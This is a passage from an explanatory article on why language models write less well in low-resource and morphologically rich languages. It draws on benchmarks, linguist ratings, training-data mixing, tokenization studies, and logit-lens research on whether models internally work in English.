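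The gap narrowed partly because high-resource languages had little room left to improve, but the rise from 0.33 to 0.51 is still a large gain. The early part of the trend is the least certain because the benchmark includes few models from before 2025.

Many recent models can reason, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and this also improves translation. Burkert and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning. Translation scores were higher with reasoning in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. A better score can thus come from extra computation when the model writes as well as from more training data.

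The newest models in these results date from June 2026. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap further.

### Noticing grammatical mistakes

In the second test, a model labels one sentence at a time as correct or as containing a grammar or spelling mistake. The test has 50 correct and 50 faulty sentences per language. One faulty Finnish sentence uses \**Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. The mistake is not visible in the English translation, so detecting it requires knowledge of the Finnish rule.

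Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both missed mistakes and false alarms:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of faulty sentences the model flags, and $FN$ is the number it misses. $TN$ is the number of correct sentences it accepts, and $FP$ is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A negative score means the model does worse than guessing.

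Suppose a model catches 20 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 correct sentences. It gives 20 + 42 = 62 right answers out of 100, which is an accuracy of 62%. Its MCC is

$$\frac{20 \times 42 - 8 \times 30}{\sqrt{28 \times 50 \times 50 \times 72}} = \frac{600}{2245} \approx 0.27$$

A model that accepted every sentence would have an accuracy of 50%, which may sound respectable. By convention, its MCC is 0.

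The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, both scored only 0.36 and got about 68% of their answers right. The median model scored −0.02. These results look much worse than the nearly faultless German and Turkish in some of the earlier studies, but they depend heavily on how the researchers chose the sentences.

#### Sentences chosen to fool models

Three linguists per language wrote the sentences and tried each one on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the models misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it, and about 83% of the candidates passed. The researchers mostly kept the sentences that the most models had misjudged. A model can therefore do worse than chance if it shares the five models' weaknesses, because the sentences were chosen to expose them.

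Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 sentences that had not made it into the benchmark. Scores rose to between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest. They describe these sentences as typical errors that were not selected to be difficult for models, but they included only sentences that at most one of the original five had got wrong. That filter removes hard sentences, so 0.94 is probably too high an estimate for ordinary text, just as 0.36 is too low.

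The selection also rules out comparisons between languages, because each language has its own sentences and nobody adjusted them to the same difficulty. Nearly all models scored at or below chance in Japanese, which has 5.72% of the web pages, while most passed the Kinyarwanda test. These results don't show that models know Kinyarwanda grammar better than Japanese grammar, since the linguists may have found harder sentences for Japanese. German is neither among the languages where nearly every model failed nor among those where most models did well.

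The test is more useful for showing what kind of mistakes models make. On average, they caught 44% of the faulty sentences and accepted 54% of the correct ones, so they leaned towards accepting a sentence. While writing the test, the linguists also found it harder in most languages to make models reject a correct sentence than accept a faulty one. A model asked to check generated text is therefore likely to miss some subtle mistakes.

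Across models, translation and grammar scores correlated at only 0.56, and the GPT-5 family translated very well but did poorly on grammar. A low MCC doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge, because the model may give the correct sentence in a minimal pair the higher probability and still answer wrongly when asked to judge it.

### Linguists' ratings in eight languages

The other RWS study, *Multilingual LLM synthetic data generation study 2.0*, measured writing directly, whereas translation and error detection are only indirect evidence of how well a model writes. Burkert and colleagues had eight models write paragraphs and ten-turn conversations, translate paragraphs from English, and rewrite sentences according to rules for spoken text. Each model produced 100 texts per task and language, and linguists rated them blind from 1 to 5.

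Professional translators had put the prompts into each language, so the models did not receive English instructions or rough machine translations. The table gives the overall scores of the top three models and of the people who did the same tasks:

| Writer | Average | Best language | Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.73 | 4.85 (French) | 4.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.61 | 4.88 (English) | 3.92 |
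| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.51 | 4.81 (English) | 3.57 |
| People | about 4.5 | – | 4.50 |

Claude's score is almost a full point lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. The English score excludes translation because English was the source language, but excluding translation from the Kinyarwanda score too would hardly change the gap. Claude would then score about 3.96 in Kinyarwanda.

Different linguists rated each language, so their scores for human texts help show whether some raters were stricter than others. Human texts scored close to 4.5 on most measures in every language, which suggests that the Kinyarwanda raters were not unusually harsh. Claude scored 0.58 points lower than people in Kinyarwanda and clearly higher than people in English. Gemini scored 0.06 points higher than people even in Kinyarwanda, which Google doesn't list as supported.

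In English, French and Polish, human writers ranked last. But the recommended time was only five minutes for a paragraph and ten for a conversation, so a model that scored higher than they did was better than a hurried first draft.

Quality also varies with the type of text. In Kinyarwanda, Claude scored 4.37 for paragraphs but only 3.59 for conversations, while Gemini scored 4.71 and 4.53. Qwen3 235B scored 1.70 for conversations, and the researchers concluded that it could not produce meaningful text in the language. A developer who tested only paragraphs could easily overestimate how well Claude writes dialogue.

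#### GPT-5's Polish

Quality does not depend only on the amount of text on the web. Polish has about 200 times as many web pages as Tagalog, but GPT-5 scored above 4.5 on every task in Tagalog, while in Polish it scored 4.26 for paragraphs and below 4.0 for conversations. Almost 17% of the ratings for its Polish paragraphs were a 1 or a 2.

The Polish raters' strictness can't explain this, since the same group gave Claude 4.77 and Gemini 4.76 for conversations. In GPT-5's conversations, they found wrong grammatical cases, mismatched genders, and speakers who did not seem to be answering each other. They suspected translationese in the paragraphs, even though the prompts were in Polish and there was nothing to translate.

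GPT-5's Chinese paragraphs were weaker still, scoring 3.81, while the next-lowest model scored 4.75. The raters often complained about unnecessary spaces and missing punctuation. There are about as many web pages in Chinese as in French, so a shortage of text is an unlikely cause.

GPT-5 also ranked first or second in Polish when it had to translate or rewrite a text. It had evidently learned a lot of Polish but wrote poorly from scratch. Burkert and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have optimized the model for tests dominated by code, logic puzzles and analysis. They have no direct evidence for this, but it would explain why a model trained on plenty of Polish still writes it badly.

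Half of the eight models, including GPT-5, scored below 4.0 for Polish conversations. Some complaints were minor, such as straight quotation marks instead of Polish ones, which a short program could correct, but wrong cases and genders are harder to fix.

Model size seems to matter too, especially for translation. Translation accuracy fell from 4.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.66 for Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, and the ranking broadly followed model size. The sizes of the top three models are estimates, because the companies behind them don't publish the figures. Size mattered less for paragraphs, where Mistral Small scored above 4.5 in six of the eight languages.

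#### Who produced the evidence

RWS produced both studies, so its commercial interest is a reason for caution about *M-GATE* too. But the studies report failures in small languages as well as signs that the gap is closing. The test sentences in *M-GATE* are private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't repeat the exact test.

The main result has some independent support. Burkert and colleagues note that LiT, another group's benchmark, also showed a collapse in low-resource languages. But LiT translates each English text through four languages in a row and then back into English, so its scores can't show how much meaning is lost in each language.

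The study of eight languages is also older than *M-GATE*. Its main results cover models up to September 2025, and it includes a partial test of a Gemini 3 Pro preview from that November. The preview scored above 4.5 for translation in every language tested, including Kinyarwanda.

### Ratings in ten African languages

In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) asked language models, mostly from 2024, to write sentences of 5 to 15 words in ten African languages. The researchers needed large amounts of text to turn into artificial speech. Linguists from Translators without Borders, a volunteer network, rated how readable and natural the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7.

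In eight languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Wolof and Chichewa, at least one model averaged above 5, which the researchers considered good enough for training speech recognition. On their scale, the English sentence "Many foods from community can help us health-wise" would be a 5, so a 5 still allows noticeable mistakes. In Kanuri and Kinande, the averages were below 4.

Kanuri and Kinande are both in class 0, the lowest on the scale by Joshi and colleagues. Their numbers of speakers would not have predicted the result, since each has roughly 10 million native speakers. Dholuo was among the eight successful languages with about half as many. The scale leaves out Dholuo, but DeRenzi and colleagues think it would probably be in class 0 or 1. So even languages near the bottom of the scale can differ in whether they are usable.

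Quality also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 in eight of the ten languages. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a small amount of data didn't help. Its Kanuri score fell from 1.55 to 1.18 after fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of Kanuri and English sentences. In Hausa, where it was already good, fine-tuning on a different set of translations barely changed its score, from 5.98 to 6.00.

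These averages are uncertain because most languages had only two or three raters, and Hausa had one. In Chichewa, Kanuri, Northern Somali and Wolof, scores varied more between raters than between models. The study also has no English ratings, so it can't show how much worse the models wrote in these languages than in English.

Rating sentences one at a time also misses repetition, so a corpus of well-rated sentences can contain far less distinct text than its size suggests. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 700,000 sentences in Chichewa, only 37% were unique. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 530,400, of which 86% were unique. Duplicates become more common as a collection grows, which slightly favours the newer model in this comparison, but the difference in size is much too small to explain the gap.

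### When a model drifts into another language

The Kanuri results were so inconsistent that DeRenzi and colleagues asked ten native speakers to rate the same 400 sentences. Seven ranked GPT-4o last, giving it average scores of 1.4 or lower. The other three ranked it first, and two of them gave it averages of at least 6.6. The lead reviewer then explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa instead of Kanuri. Under the rating instructions, these sentences should have received low scores, but some raters had judged them as if Hausa were acceptable.

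This failure is called language confusion. A model may write a whole text in the wrong language, change language between sentences or insert single foreign words. The wrong language usually has more training text than the requested one, as Hausa does compared with Kanuri. GPT-4.5 wrote mostly Kanuri in the same test but often switched into Hausa. Xia and colleagues' raters also saw weaker models mix Mandarin into Cantonese.

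Models also switch to English in languages with much more data. In the study of eight languages, Burkert and colleagues report that Llama 4 Maverick wrote two of its Polish conversations entirely in English, and that Mistral Small 3.2 sometimes switched to English for a single turn. GPT-5 used English words such as "deal" and "chunks" in French. Such words can be hard to classify because speakers do borrow from English, but the French raters found these unnatural.

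An average rating can completely hide the fact that a model wrote in the wrong language. GPT-4o wrote fluent Hausa instead of Kanuri, but its average rating from the ten Kanuri speakers, about 2.6 out of 7, suggests poor Kanuri. Hardly any of the raters gave a score near that average. With two raters, the 95% confidence interval was 5.86 points wide on a scale that spans 6 points. A developer who picked two of these ten people at random would have had a 53% chance of getting at least one who ranked the Hausa sentences first.

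Automatic checks can miss text in the wrong language. A language identification program will recognize an English conversation in a Polish collection, but it can distinguish Kanuri from Hausa only if its developers had enough reliable Kanuri text to train it. Round-trip translation could also miss the error. If a model translates an English sentence into Hausa instead of Kanuri, then translates the Hausa back correctly, the two English sentences will match.

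## Why do scarce data and rich word formation lead to errors?

A model sees little text in a small language, and in a language like Turkish that text contains far more word forms than English text does. Many of the forms the model may have to write are therefore rare or missing in its training data. Experiments have measured how much performance is lost by repeating scarce text and by fitting many languages into one model, but the evidence that rare forms lead to errors is correlational. The popular explanation that models make mistakes because token boundaries don't match suffix boundaries has less support.

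### How developers mix languages

Translation scores and web pages correlate at 0.86 across languages, but that figure doesn't explain how a shortage of text turns into errors. The process starts with the training mix. If developers sampled text in proportion to what is available, small languages would hardly appear, so they usually sample those languages more often. If language $i$ has a share $q_i$ of the data, the probability of drawing text from it is

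$$p_i = \frac{q_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j q_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the original proportions, and 0 gives every language the same share. Many papers state the temperature instead, which is $1/\alpha$.

Suppose a collection has only three languages, whose shares of the web are 41%, 6% and 1%, roughly those of English, German and Turkish. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, use an $\alpha$ of 0.3. The three powers are then 0.765, 0.430 and 0.251, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column:

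| Share of the web | In proportion ($\alpha$ = 1) | $\alpha$ = 0.7 | $\alpha$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 85.4% | 74.9% | 52.9% |
| 6% | 12.5% | 19.5% | 29.7% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 17.4% |

The largest language has 41 times as much text as the smallest, but with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 the model is trained on only three times as much of it. Some developers adjust the mix much less. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), which covers eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, a temperature of 1.21 reduced the share of English from 94.3% to 89.7%, the same share as in Llama 2's training data.

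Training on more text from low-resource languages can make a model worse at high-resource ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares language mixes for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the developers lowered $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.3 to oversample the low-resource language, its perplexity improved from 3.55 to 3.22, but perplexity worsened in all four high-resource languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they stopped oversampling the others.

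### The cost of repeating scarce text

Oversampling repeats existing text rather than adding new text. Suppose the three languages have 410, 60 and 10 billion tokens, and the developer trains on 480 billion. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, 83 billion of the training tokens come from the smallest language, so the model trains on the same 10 billion about eight times, while 38% of the English text goes unused.

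A model that reads the same sentences too often starts to memorize them and gets worse at predicting new ones. Sedova, Seto and colleagues measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They cut a German collection to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with practically unlimited English in varying proportions. They did more than 2,000 training runs, some with French, Swahili or specialist texts in place of German.

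As the German text was repeated, predictions of unseen German first improved and then got worse. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of training, up to 15 to 20. An older rule of thumb allowed about four, but it came from experiments that repeated the entire training set. When only the German is repeated, the fresh English text mixed in with it seems to delay memorization. Larger models started to memorize sooner but still had better results before they did.

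Each repetition is worth less than the one before. Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of reading $D$ tokens $r$ times as

$$D \left[ 1 + r_1 \left( 1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1} \right) \right]$$

where $r_1$ controls how quickly the benefit fades. If $r_1$ were 10, for example, reading 10 billion tokens 15 times would be worth about as much as 85 billion fresh tokens, rather than 150 billion.

By these results, eight repetitions are acceptable. But a language with Guarani's share of the web, 0.001%, would have only 10 million tokens in the same collection. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 would assign it about 10 billion tokens of training, or a thousand repetitions. UniMax prevents this by capping the number of repetitions and dividing the rest of the training evenly among the other languages. This keeps the model from memorizing the Guarani text, but it still trains on very little Guarani text.

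### Sharing one model among many languages

A model stores what it learns in a fixed number of parameters, so adding languages can leave less room for each one. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality.

Dag and colleagues trained some models on 12 languages and others on 200, then compared their predictions in the original 12. They compared the models at points where each had seen the same amount of text in a given language, so a shortage of text could not explain any difference. In ordinary models, going from 12 to 200 languages raised the average loss by 0.080, or about 8% higher perplexity.

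In models with 32 "experts", the loss rose by only 0.014, a penalty 83% smaller than without them. Experts are alternative blocks of parameters. The model uses one block for each token, so it can store more without much extra computation. When Dag and colleagues repeated the training at one model size with different random starting points, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%.

An average can also hide losses in individual languages. In one comparison, a model trained on 200 languages needed almost twice as much computation to match the average quality of a model trained on 50, and even then it was worse in 32 of the original 50 languages.

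Crowding seems to harm larger models less. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages and kept the amount of English data constant. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to their data, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they oversampled the languages with little data, it rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. The ordinary models in the other study had at most 590 million parameters. Leading commercial models are far larger than those in either study, so crowding probably explains little of the gap between their English and their Turkish.

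Adding English to the training data doesn't necessarily make a model worse in other languages. Foroutan and colleagues trained smaller models in which they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of the mix. Predictions in the other languages hardly changed. They got worse only when the total was fixed and English replaced other text.

### Most word forms are rare

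A Turkish word has many more forms than an English one, so the same amount of text gives a model fewer examples of each form. An English noun has two common forms, such as *house* and *houses*, while the Turkish *ev* ("house") has 84 combinations of number, possessor and case. The English verb *come* has four forms (*come*, *comes*, *came* and *coming*), while *gel-* ("come") has 60 from just five tenses, six persons and a choice between positive and negative (5 × 6 × 2). *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) cites an estimate that a single Turkish root may have millions of forms.

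An invented example shows how quickly a form becomes rare. Suppose an English and a Turkish corpus each mention houses 10,000 times, and 20% of the mentions are plural. *Houses* then occurs about 2,000 times. In Turkish, suppose that 3% of the mentions also have the suffix for "our" and 5% have *-den* ("from"), and that the suffixes occur independently of one another. The expected number of times that *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") occurs is

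$$10{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.03 \times 0.05 = 3$$

For a noun with only 100 mentions, the expected number is 0.03, so the corpus would almost certainly not contain this form.

The suffixes themselves are common, since *-den* would occur 500 times with *ev* alone. They also follow a fixed order, which *Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026) describes as number, possessor, then case. A model that has learned the suffixes and their order can build a form it has never seen. GPT-4's errors with invented Turkish roots suggest that it had only partly learned to do this.

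German has fewer endings than Turkish, but writers freely join nouns into new compounds, so German text also contains many words that appear rarely or never in a model's training data.

#### Accuracy on rare Arabic forms

*YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write rare forms in Arabic. Conjunctions and pronouns attach to Arabic verbs, so a single word can mean "and they write it". The researchers calculate that about 36,000 dictionary words could have up to 4.4 billion forms with such attachments, and 3.6 million without them.

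The benchmark contains 663,804 items. For each item, the model receives a dictionary word, its English meaning and a list of grammatical features, and must write the matching form. GPT-5.4 did best of the seven models. The table shows its accuracy when given ten worked examples, grouped by how often the form occurs in a large frequency list. Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, so the second column is closer to everyday writing.

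| Occurrences of the form | Correct with vowel marks | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 81.3% | 88.4% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| 1 to 10 | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| None | 52.3% | 71.1% |

Accuracy fell slowly from the most common forms to those that occur a few times, then dropped by 10 to 13 points for forms that never occur. The frequency of the dictionary word mattered much less. In the part of the test without attached words, GPT-5.4 got 59% of the forms right for common words and 55% for words missing from a reference corpus. A model may therefore get some forms of a word wrong even when the word itself is common.

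The result is a correlation. The frequencies come from outside text collections, because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.4's training data. Rare forms also tend to have more parts, so they might be harder even if the model had seen them as often as common ones. To test whether rarity itself causes the errors, researchers would have to add or remove particular forms in the training text and then test the model on them.

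GPT-5.4 did worst when the requested form did not exist. It recognized this only 12.5% of the time, and in the remaining cases it usually wrote a form anyway. For example, *maktab* ("office") has no feminine, and adding the feminine ending produces *maktaba*, which means "library".

About 60% of the items test forms that never occur in the frequency list and that a model writing freely would rarely use, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5.4 would get a third of the words in an Arabic letter wrong. Arabic also inserts vowels into the root, while Turkish mostly adds suffixes, so the size of the drop may differ in Turkish.

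### How a tokenizer splits words

A model reads and writes text as tokens, so *-den* may never appear as a separate unit. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new token. It then counts again and repeats the process until it has as many tokens as the developer wants, often tens of thousands. The tokenizer splits new words by applying the same merges in the same order.

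With an invented set of merges, *evlerimizden* could go through these stages:

1. e · v · l · e · r · i · m · i · z · d · e · n
2. e · v · l · er · i · m · i · z · d · en
3. ev · ler · im · iz · den
4. ev · ler · imiz · den
5. ev · lerimiz · den

The last merge joins the plural to the possessive because the two often occur together. In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, Altinok (2026) found the same split with a related method and a vocabulary of 20,000 to 32,000 tokens. With 10,000 or fewer tokens, the method split the word into single letters.

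A German compound can also be split in the wrong place. *Staubecken* usually means "reservoir", from *Stau* ("damming") and *Becken* ("basin"), but it can also be read as "dusty corners", from *Staub* ("dust") and *Ecken* ("corners"). A tokenizer whose merges produce *Staub* and *ecken* (another invented example) would split the word this way even in a text about dams, because it ignores context. The model then has to infer the meaning from the surrounding words.

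For $N$ words, where $|t(w_i)|$ is the number of tokens in word $w_i$, the fertility (tokens per word) is

$$\text{fertility} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |t(w_i)|$$

Altinok gives the example *Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük* ("We left our houses and returned to Ankara"). A tokenizer that splits by suffixes divides the five words into 4, 2, 1, 3 and 2 tokens, so the fertility (the average number of tokens per word) is 12 / 5 = 2.4. In Altinok's largest Turkish corpus, fertility ranged from 6.6 with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens to 1.18 with a vocabulary of 128,000. Higher fertility makes text slower and more expensive to generate.

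### Do badly placed cuts cause errors?

Tokenizers built mainly for English often split Turkish words at arbitrary points, and *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal models, states that this hurts performance. This is plausible, because a model has to learn a suffix again for each different token that contains it. For example, a byte-pair tokenizer that Şakar trained on Turkish text split *köpeğim* ("my dog") into *köp* and *eğim* (the Turkish word for "slope"), although the suffix is *-im*.

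*Mecellem Models* compares existing Turkish models and finds that those with more whole Turkish words and suffixes in their tokenizer's vocabulary tended to do better. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the tokenizer was responsible.

Altinok trained a series of models that differed only in their tokenizers, which comes closer to an experiment. Altinok concludes that tokens should follow the boundaries between suffixes and recommends medium-sized vocabularies, but the scores only partly support this. Tokens matched the boundaries best with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while sentiment classification was most accurate with 52,000 or 128,000. The models also label text rather than write it, so the study doesn't measure errors in generated Turkish.

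#### Evidence from Arabic

In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to form Arabic words by combining a root with a pattern of vowels and other letters. Some of the roots were invented.

| Model | Tokens per word | Word parts kept whole | Correct with invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 56% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 33% | 92% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 49% | 52% |
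| ALLaM | 1.24 | 84% | 20% |

GPT-4's tokenizer splits most word parts, yet the model formed 92% of the words correctly. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, keeps most parts whole but formed only 20% correctly. It sometimes replaced an invented word with a real one that looked similar. Alakeel and colleagues conclude that a match between tokens and word parts is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming words correctly.

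There is stronger evidence that well-placed splits aren't necessary than that they aren't sufficient. ALLaM's tokenizer keeps word parts whole mainly because it rarely splits words, and it splits at only 6% of the boundaries between parts, so it is a poor test of whether well-placed splits are sufficient. Fanar's tokenizer, the only one designed around word parts, doesn't split at many of these boundaries either. The models also differ in size, training data and how well they follow instructions, and Alakeel and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations can't establish cause. A better tokenizer could still help a particular model.

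#### A test in Turkish

Şakar kept the model the same and changed the tokenizer. Morpheus, a tokenizer designed to cut Turkish words between suffixes, matched the suffix boundaries much better than a byte-pair tokenizer did. Şakar then trained a 58-million-parameter model on the output of each and measured in bits per character how well it predicted new text. Lower is better on this measure, and long tokens give no advantage.

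The model with Morpheus needed 1.451 bits per character, compared with 1.411 for the byte-pair version, so its predictions were about 3% worse despite the better cuts. The comparison was slightly unfair to Morpheus because it produces shorter tokens. Both models trained on 164 million tokens, which amounted to 624 million characters of text for Morpheus and 815 million for the byte-pair version. Şakar also trained each model only once. An earlier version of the paper ranked Morpheus ahead, but that was because a program had removed punctuation from the Morpheus text.

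The older Turkish experiments that Altinok reviews had equally mixed results. One found small but consistent gains from keeping suffixes whole, while another found that a tokenizer based on word parts did slightly worse than standard ones. None of these experiments counted wrong suffixes in generated text.

A tokenizer can cause spelling errors directly if it changes the text. One rule-based Turkish tokenizer stores *-ler* and *-lar* as the same unit and uses vowel harmony to choose between them when it turns tokens back into text. *Saat* ("hour") is an exception that takes *-ler*, although its last vowel would normally require *-lar*, so *saatlerde* ("at the hours") becomes the non-word \**saatlarda*. The tokenizer altered almost 5% of the 30,204 words that Şakar tested, while byte-pair encoding on raw bytes returned every word unchanged.

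#### The amount of text matters more

In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025), Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor used published test scores to check whether models do better when their tokens match word parts. The closeness of the match explained at most 2.4% of the variation in the scores, and models with closer matches did slightly worse. Like the Arabic study's result, this is a correlation, and most of the tests measure understanding rather than writing.

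Arnett and Bergen investigated why models do worse in agglutinative languages than in languages like English. Tokenizers splitting words in the wrong places could not explain the gap, because tokens matched word parts better in the agglutinative languages. Tokenizers split words at 66% of the boundaries between word parts that Arnett and Bergen checked in those languages, compared with 53% in the others.

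The amount of text was a better explanation. Some languages need more bytes than others to express the same content, because of their writing systems and longer words, so files of equal size can contain different amounts of information. Arnett and Bergen examined small models, each trained on a single language, whose developers had corrected for this. Perplexity was still 8% higher in agglutinative languages, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a model given enough Turkish text would lose much of its disadvantage, though it doesn't prove that Turkish is as easy to learn as English, because perplexity is an unreliable way to compare languages.

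### Noise in small web corpora

A small corpus may contain even less usable text than its size suggests, because programs that identify languages make mistakes. The effect is much greater in small languages. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, and a program recognizes 95% of the pages in each language but also wrongly assigns to that language one in 100,000 of all other pages. A small language would then receive about 10,000 wrong pages, which could outnumber the correct ones.

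| | German | A very small language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 60,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly identified | 57,000,000 | 950 |
| Wrongly added from other languages | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Share of the corpus that is wrong | 0.02% | 91% |

The program is equally accurate in both cases, but the small corpus consists mostly of other languages. Errors are also harder to notice if they come from a related language. A model trained on a Kanuri corpus full of Hausa could learn to write Hausa when asked for Kanuri, though no one has shown that this caused the confusion DeRenzi and colleagues found. Small corpora can also contain menus, lists of keywords and machine-translated pages.

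Oversampling repeats this noise along with the good text. Foroutan and colleagues attribute part of the curse of multilinguality to noisy data in small languages, which could explain why English loss rose slightly when they oversampled those languages. But they changed the amount of text in small languages without separately changing its quality, so crowding could also explain the rise.

Strict filtering removes noise but leaves less text, so the same text is repeated more often during training. Sedova and colleagues tested this trade-off with English web pages. They trained one model on a mix that included only the best 1% of pages and another on a mix that included pages from roughly the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the stricter filter and 2.33 with the broader one. For a small language, keeping some mediocre pages may therefore work better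 than repeating a few excellent ones, as long as the pages are in the right language.

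## Why does grammatical text still read as if translated from English?

Models train on plenty of German and make few grammatical mistakes in it, yet Valentini and colleagues' classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages as translated. A shortage of text doesn't explain this, though it may help explain wrong suffixes in Turkish. Researchers have suggested three causes, which could all be true at once. A model may work out what to say in an internal form close to English, the German text it trains on may itself be translated, and the examples that developers use after pretraining may teach it to phrase things too literally.

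### Reading a model's intermediate layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, its state at a given position is a long list of numbers. Normally only the last state becomes a list of token probabilities. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion early. Leaving out a rescaling step, the probabilities after layer $\ell$ are

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(U h_\ell)$$

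where $h_\ell$ is the state, the matrix $U$ turns it into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to three sizes of Llama 2. The model's training data was mostly English and only 0.17% German, though that share still came to 3.4 billion tokens. Each prompt needed one obvious next word in an unmistakable language. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") and an opening quotation mark for the answer.

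The largest model has 80 layers. Up to about layer 40, the lens produced nearly random tokens. From layer 41 to 70, the English word was the most likely, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers. The smaller models showed a similar pattern, as did tests with German, French and Russian.

Those prompts allowed only one right answer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four newer models write sentences freely in German, French, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of the German words from Mixtral 8x22B and 58% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Averaged over the languages, Gemma 2 27B had the highest share and Aya-23 35B, which was trained on the most languages, had the lowest.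 These figures include words such as *Winter*, which are spelled the same in both languages and so can't show whether the model went through English.

Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, articles and prepositions seldom did. This doesn't quite match the German classifier's results, in which the function word *auch* was the strongest single clue. A model working from an English-like plan could still omit *auch* because nothing in the plan would require it, but neither study tested this.

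Schut and colleagues also tested whether changing the states changes the output. To push a model towards a topic, they took the difference between its states for contrasting texts, such as ones about love and hate, and added it to the model's state as it wrote. Differences computed from English sentences worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language, so the English-like states affect what the model writes.

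### Why an English-like state doesn't prove translation

The logit lens can only express a state as tokens, even if the state represents a concept in no particular language. In an invented example, a state consists of two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for language. The score of each token is the sum of the products with its own two numbers:

| Token | Concept | Language | Score for state (3, 0) | Score for state (3, 2) |
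|---|---|---|---|---|
| *flower* | 1.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| *Blume* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

With only these two tokens, the lens gives *flower* a probability of 77% in the first state, although the state's language value is zero. The English token lies closer to the concept, perhaps because it appeared far more often in the training data. When a later layer raises the language value to 2, *Blume* leads with 69%, without the model having chosen an English word and translated it.

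Wendler and colleagues interpret their results in much the same way. They suggest that the middle layers work with concepts biased towards English, and point out that the lens misses much of the state there because it hardly affects the token scores. Schut and colleagues argue for a stronger role for English, since steering should work equally well from every language if the concepts were truly shared. In one of their examples, "growing" appeared in Llama's layers several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb *kweken* ("grow"). That hints at planning in English, but the example shows only a single word, not a complete English sentence.

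### Newer evidence on internal English

The choice of method affects how much English researchers find. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same intermediate states in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens detected the most English. A tuned lens, which learns to convert an intermediate state into the final one before decoding it, mostly detected the language of the task, as did a method that compares each state with typical states for each language.

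The model may still pass through English, because a tuned lens learns to predict the final German word and so could hide that step. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine which method is right, because there is no independent record of a model's internal language.

The mix of languages in the training data also matters. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared three models as they translated from English into Chinese. English dominated the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1, and Chinese dominated those of a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese. Aya-23, which was trained on a more balanced mix, also activated other languages such as Japanese, though English remained strong.

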